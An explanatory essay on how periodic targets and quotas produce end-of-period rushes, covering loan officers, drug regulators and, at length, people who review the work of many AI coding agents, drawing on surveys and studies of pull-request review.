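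*For Sales Quota Periods, One Size Doesn't Fit All*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a later study by Chung, Byungyeon Kim and Byoung Park that also examined a Swedish electronics retailer's switch to daily quotas. The study suggests that frequent targets help most with people who give little weight to the future. If so, a single period for the whole workforce will be too long for some and too short for others.

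### Reminders and small early prizes

Loan officers at Bancamia, a Colombian bank that makes very small loans, had weekly targets but still left much of their work until the last week of the month, just before the bank calculated their bonuses. According to *Carrots and sticks* (Pink, 2011), the bonuses made up about 35% of their pay, and missing the weekly targets cost them 5% of their commissions. The delay reduced the officers' own earnings and caused cash-flow problems for the bank.

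Cadena, Schoar and colleagues (2011) tested a milder remedy in *Fighting Procrastination in the Workplace*. Loan officers in some branches received reminders and could win small prizes, such as cinema tickets, for meeting short-term goals early, while the other branches carried on as before. The experiment ran in 2008 and 2009 and covered 61 branches, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Fighting Procrastination among Loan Officers in Colombia*.

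Officers in the first group met more of their goals, spread their work more evenly and earned more, even excluding the prizes. They were also more satisfied and less stressed, and the quality of their loans didn't change. J-PAL's *The Impact of Credit Scores on Lending in Colombia* reports that the scheme was so popular with staff that the bank decided to restart it on its own.

A cinema ticket is worth far less than 35% of someone's pay, so the officers' response fits present bias better than a rational preference for late work. A small prize this week may motivate a present-biased officer even when a large bonus at the end of the month does not. But Cadena and colleagues conclude that including branch managers was central to the scheme's success, because they reinforced the reminders and helped officers plan. The prizes might have achieved much less without the managers' help.

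The unchanged loan quality is good news for the bank, but it doesn't show that spreading out work improves decisions, because the Colombian officers may never have lowered their standards in the last week.

### Smoothing approvals and checking them twice

Drug regulators have no quota to redesign, so Cohen, Gurun and Li propose changing how approvals are handled. In a brief for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, they suggest requiring regulators to spread approvals more evenly over the year, or putting some of the drugs approved in busy periods into a "holding tank" for another review before the final go-ahead. Nobody has tested either idea, and the brief doesn't work out the details.

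Smoothing would affect only about six December approvals a year. By one count, American regulators issued about 90 approvals a year, 13 or 14 of them in December. An even spread would put seven or eight in each month.

A rule about approval dates might change only the dates. Reviewers could still rush in December and hold the finished approvals until January, which would delay the drugs without making them safer. To help, the rule would have to change when reviewers do the work, for example by setting earlier dates for the main meetings and for drafting the label.

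The holding tank addresses quality more directly, and it could use reviewers' time in January, when fewer approvals are due. It would work best if different people did the second review, since the original team might confirm its own decision. Patients would wait longer, even for safe drugs. Reviewers who knew a colleague would check their work might also take less care the first time.

The case for either proposal depends on how much harm the December rush does, which is still uncertain. A trial could tell us more than another analysis of past approvals. An agency could have a second team review a random sample of December approvals, count how often that team changed the dose, the warnings or the decision, and compare that rate with the rate for a random sample from a quiet month.

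## What periodic targets would do to people supervising AI agents

If an employer set a weekly or monthly target for someone who supervises many AI agents, she would probably leave more of her reviews to the end of the period, and her hurried decisions would lean towards approval. This is an inference from how patent examiners, police officers and other reviewers with quotas behave. There seems to be no published study of when supervisors of agents make their decisions, although there is a good deal of evidence about the job itself.

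### One reviewer and many agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running tests, with little further instruction. An agent fleet is many agents working in parallel whose actions or output one person must review. The reviewer may approve an action before an agent takes it, check a finished report, or review a pull request, which is a proposed code change that takes effect once someone merges it. Most of the research is about pull requests.

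Most users of AI agents still run only a few at once, though the figures conflict. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent tool, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. According to Buteau's summary of that research, *Agentic AI turns work into delegation*, about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two sessions at once in the week studied. Among OpenAI's own staff, only 10.7% ran a single workflow at a time, and 28.6% managed five or more agents. But Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that more than 60% of users run several tasks at once at some point in the day, and Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* puts the share at about 50%.

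Surveys from companies that sell to developers are harder to interpret. Temporal's *How engineers use AI agents today* gives a median of five agents, but respondents were reporting how many their team was running. Tessl's *Why Developers Hit a Wall at 4 AI Agents* (2026) puts a person's practical limit at four. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a survey in which 59% of respondents used agents at work, and 63% rarely or never let them run entirely unattended.

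The heaviest users are a better guide to where the job may be going. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the top 1% of its internal users regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June 2026. Reviewing all of that in an eight-hour day would mean checking more than seven and a half hours of agent work every hour.

Reviewers already struggle with much less. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week reviewing code. About 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35% said their reviews were less thorough than they wanted at least as often. Far more respondents said each problem had grown since AI began writing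 code than said it had shrunk. Only 9% of the developers who received the survey answered it, and those who find reviewing a burden may have been more likely to reply.

### The targets employers set

Employers' known targets mostly count what developers produce or how much they use AI, and few count reviews. One developer told Newman and colleagues about a requirement to merge three pull requests a week. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and ranked staff by the number of tokens they used, the units of text that AI companies bill for, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the ranking, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon has reportedly since shut the ranking down, according to the human resources association SHRM.

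A target for merged code still puts pressure on review. If a developer's agents write the code, most of what remains before she meets the target is her own checking and a colleague's approval. One interviewee told Newman and colleagues about code authors in a rush: "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence on such a target comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer per month within twelve months. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

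Developers' monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement barely changed output. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as she used it more.

The number of people reviewing code grew much more slowly than the code.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, company-wide | 100 | 310 |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 100 | 150 |
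| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human-written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The first two rows are indexed to 100. Multiplying the rows gives a rough estimate of how many pull requests had no human review. For every 100 pull requests before the change, about 11 had none. Afterwards there were 310, and about 99 had none, a ninefold increase. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month before and after the change, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled.

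He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They describe the share of pull requests that developers eventually merge as essentially flat, although it drifted from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These measures could miss many problems. He and colleagues themselves point out that a merge rate is not very informative once review has become lenient or automated, since bad changes then get through as easily as good ones. Counting reversals catches only faults that someone notices and fixes by undoing the change, and patching the fault may be quicker. A security hole can stay hidden for years. The test of follow-up fixes counted only those the same author made in the same code repository within 7 or 14 days. None of the measures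 covers outages or code that has become harder to maintain.

The study also can't show whether anyone rushed. The researchers grouped their data by month, so a company that merged half its code on the last day of each month would look the same as one that merged it evenly through the month. Their data end in April 2026, two months before the twelve-month deadline, when a rush to meet the target would have been most likely. The underlying records have exact times, so someone with access to them could check.

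### What is known about timing

Existing data on days of the week show when agents submit code or when developers merge it, but don't link either to a target. Amplifying, which tracks agents' pull requests on public projects, found 2.3% fewer per day at weekends than on weekdays between May and October 2026. The dip was 22% for GitHub's Copilot agent, while Anthropic's Claude Code submitted about as many per day at weekends as on weekdays.

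Honeycomb, a software company, has its most merges on Wednesdays, when it holds no meetings, and this was also true before AI. Merges on a peak day rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. The company says its average over all calendar days is about half the peak, so if nobody merged at weekends, Wednesday would be about 40% busier than the average weekday. This suggests that a day without interruptions can produce a cluster of that size without a deadline.

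Usage allowances may also cause rushes. Codex users get an allowance that resets every five hours, every week or every month, depending on the plan, according to OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex*. An allowance sets a maximum rather than a minimum, as a quota does, but it can also create a deadline. Someone with 40% of her allowance left on the evening before it resets has a reason to use it up by running more agents, whose output she then has to review the next morning.

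The evidence that people do this is anecdotal. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Questions about an unexpected Codex usage reset and new quota period*, a user complained that an unscheduled reset had upset people who were planning around their remaining allowance. In another thread, *Why did the weekly count start over from scratch?*, a user described planning very carefully when to work. Any such rushes would be hard to see in industry-wide totals, because users' weeks start on different days. For example, OpenAI's *Paid weekly Work and Codex rate limit resets* explains that after a paid reset, the next week begins with the user's first request.

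### Whether the work would pile up

The other jobs suggest that end-of-period rushes happen only when reviewers have a standing backlog and control when they finish each case. Patent examiners meet both conditions, but New York police officers, who made more of their arrests early in the month, have no standing backlog.

Like an examiner, someone who approves her own agents' work usually has reviews waiting. More than half of the people Newman and colleagues surveyed said it had become harder to keep up with the volume of reviews. If the queue does run out, she can ask an agent for more work. Her decisions are also far smaller than an examiner's. An examiner can't fit two weeks of 12-hour decisions into one day, but a supervisor can approve 300 items in an afternoon if she barely reads them.

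A developer who must merge three changes by Friday evening would have more reason to start early if each one also needed a colleague's approval. In He and colleagues' data for 2026, a tenth of the pull requests that drew human comments took more than about 73 hours from the first edit to the final decision, so she would risk missing the deadline if she started the last change on Wednesday. The rush might then fall on her colleagues, who would receive everybody's requests in the middle of the week. If the company let software approve changes automatically, she could safely wait until Friday again.

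Some batching would also be sensible. About a fifth of respondents in Newman and colleagues' survey said they had been doing related reviews together more often, to avoid switching between subjects. A cluster of similar items on a Thursday afternoon may therefore be a result of good planning.

### Which way the errors would lean

Approval is usually the quickest decision for a supervisor of agents. She can approve a pull request without giving a reason, but to reject it she has to explain what is wrong and review it again. If her target counts merged changes, approving also brings her closer to it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) draws on earlier research to argue that time pressure leads reviewers to inspect changes hastily, approve them as a formality or leave them unreviewed, and that long queues often build up for particular team members.

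A target that counted reviews instead of merges could push supervisors toward rejecting work rather than approving it. A supervisor who earned one count for every decision, whether approval or rejection, could send an item back with a vague request to improve it, receive a new version within minutes, and earn a second count by deciding on that. This would be a much faster version of the shotgun rejection at the patent office.

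People who maintain public software projects may also find rejection easier, because they usually owe the sender nothing. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 33,707 pull requests written by agents. Maintainers merged 28.3% of them almost instantly, but others took a lot of attention, and some agents abandoned the exchange after subjective feedback. The paper proposes a model that uses features such as a change's size to predict which pull requests will take a lot of effort to review, so that maintainers can reject weak ones early. A hurried maintainer who relied on it too heavily would turn away some good work.

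A wrong approval does more harm when nobody can undo it. Developers can usually reverse a code change until other changes build on it, but nobody can recall an email that an agent has sent to a thousand customers. Wrongly rejecting an agent's work does less harm because the agent can try again, but the reviewer then has to read the new version. These extra rounds may already be common. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code, although He and colleagues found no increase at their company.

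In many cases, nobody makes a visible decision. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* covers 268 agent-written changes that developers merged in July and August 2026, and 54.5% had no human reviewer on GitHub. The person who ran the agent may still have read the code before submitting it.

### How agents differ from patent applications

Agents can keep working while the reviewer sleeps, so her decisions can be uneven across the week even if she never rushes or puts anything off. Suppose a fleet of agents produces items steadily around the clock and she clears her queue by 5 p.m. every weekday. Monday's queue has built up over 72 of the week's 168 hours, so she makes 43% of her decisions on Monday and about 14% on each other weekday. An analyst who expected 20% a day would mistake this for front-loading, and would also miss a modest rush that raised Friday's share from 14% to 20%.

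The harm from a late review depends on what the agents do in the meantime. If they wait, a reviewer who leaves everything until Friday wastes most of the work they could have done that week. If they carry on, they may build on a faulty change. One team in Newman and colleagues' study had several interdependent pull requests at the same time, which made it impossible to know what merging any of them would do.

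Agents can also produce easy items on demand. A supervisor who is three short of a quota on Friday can ask for three trivial fixes, much as some Amazon employees invented tasks to use up tokens. He et al. looked for such padding and found little sign of it. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. But these figures cover whole months, so they wouldn't show whether the smallest changes bunched up at the end.

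Delaying review can also let an agent, or several copies of it, repeat the same fault in more items, whereas a patent examiner who delays doesn't cause more faulty applications to arrive. Suppose an agent makes the same mistake in eight items a day, starting on Monday. If the reviewer notices that evening and corrects the agent's instructions, she has eight items to repair. If she first looks on Friday evening, she has 40 to repair.

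Repeated faults also make a bad week worse. Suppose a hurried reviewer misses half of all faults. If 40 items each contain an unrelated fault, she will miss about 20. If all 40 contain the same fault, and she either recognises it or doesn't, she will still miss 20 on average, but none in half the weeks and all 40 in the other half.

It isn't clear how often agents repeat themselves in this way. Newman and colleagues' interviewees, mostly chosen for their heavy review loads, said they saw the same mistakes more often than before. In the survey, 24% of respondents said this happened more often and 32% said less often.

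An employer could measure reviewers' work far better than researchers could at the patent office, where they mostly had only the dates of decisions. Software can log when a reviewer opened an item and when she decided, which would help distinguish a real rush from finished work held back. But an open window doesn't prove that anyone is reading, and some people review code in a separate tool. For a stronger test, the employer could plant known faults in randomly chosen items and compare how many she caught on the last day with how many she caught earlier. The comparison could still be skewed if she left the hardest items until the last day.

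### Counting waiting time instead

An employer could reward short waits, as the US patent office did in 2011. Suppose a reviewer must decide 300 items a week, with 150 arriving on Monday morning and 150 on Friday morning. On days when she reviews, she does so for eight hours.

| Reviewer's approach | Decisions in the week | Item-days of waiting | Average wait | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
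| Decides each batch on the day it arrives | 300 | 0 | 0 days | 3.2 minutes |
| Leaves everything until Friday | 300 | 600 | 2 days | 1.6 minutes |
| Approves every item on arrival without reading it | 300 | 0 | 0 days | A few seconds |

All three reviewers have the same weekly count. The one who waits until Friday holds 150 items for four days each, or 600 item-days, and a measure of average waiting time shows the delay.

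But a reviewer who reads nothing gets a perfect score on the same measure. A more precise target, set in hours of waiting time, would make this worse. If 60 items are waiting when a careful reviewer starts work and she spends eight minutes on each, they wait about four hours on average. Someone who approves them all at once without reading them cuts the average to almost zero.

The patent office's experience is only partly reassuring. Its reform brought no visible loss of accuracy, but a hasty first decision there was usually a rejection, which the applicant could contest, whereas an agent won't complain when a reviewer wrongly approves its work.

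Any measure of waiting time also has to allow for nights. If items arrive evenly around the clock and the reviewer works eight hours a day, two-thirds of them arrive while she is away and wait eight hours on average before she returns. Even if she decided every item as soon as she could, the average wait across all items would be more than five hours. Unless the employer counts only working hours, she can improve her score by approving items on her phone at night.

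He and colleagues suggest that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, decide in advance which changes can go through without a human, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. If a depth target counted comments, reviewers could meet it by having an AI write them. Among the developers in Newman and colleagues' survey who used AI for reviewing, 23% had it post comments automatically and unedited. Having a second person recheck a random sample of approvals would be harder to game, but it would take up more review time, which is already short.

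### Time to review

Newman and colleagues mention that OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, a large open-source project, require human review of every pull request. The company StrongDM instead tells its agents that humans must not review code. Requiring human review does little to prevent rushed reviews unless the rule also covers the time or care a review needs, because a silent approval after five seconds can otherwise satisfy it.

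When Newman and colleagues asked developers to pick the two most helpful measures they had seen, 27% chose having authors check their own work first, 16% chose having management encourage reviewing, and 11% chose assigning more people or hours to it. Developers who used AI to review code reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, although most of them said it made their reviews faster and better.

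The size of the target may matter more than its timing. A reviewer with eight hours a week, in the middle of the survey's typical range, has 96 seconds for each of 300 items even if she spreads the work evenly. If a proper check takes eight minutes, she can do only 60. Producing code faster also gains little if the code then waits for review. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from Faros AI, a company that analyses software teams, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests while review time rose by 91%.

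A patent office can't stop inventors from applying, but a supervisor of AI agents can run fewer of them, or let each one start a new task only after she has reviewed its last. Osmani, in *Your parallel Agent limit*, argues from his experience as a programmer that people can supervise more agents than they can understand. On that view, a supervisor should run no more agents than she has time to review. This cap would also remove the standing backlog, leaving less opportunity to put off reviews until Friday.
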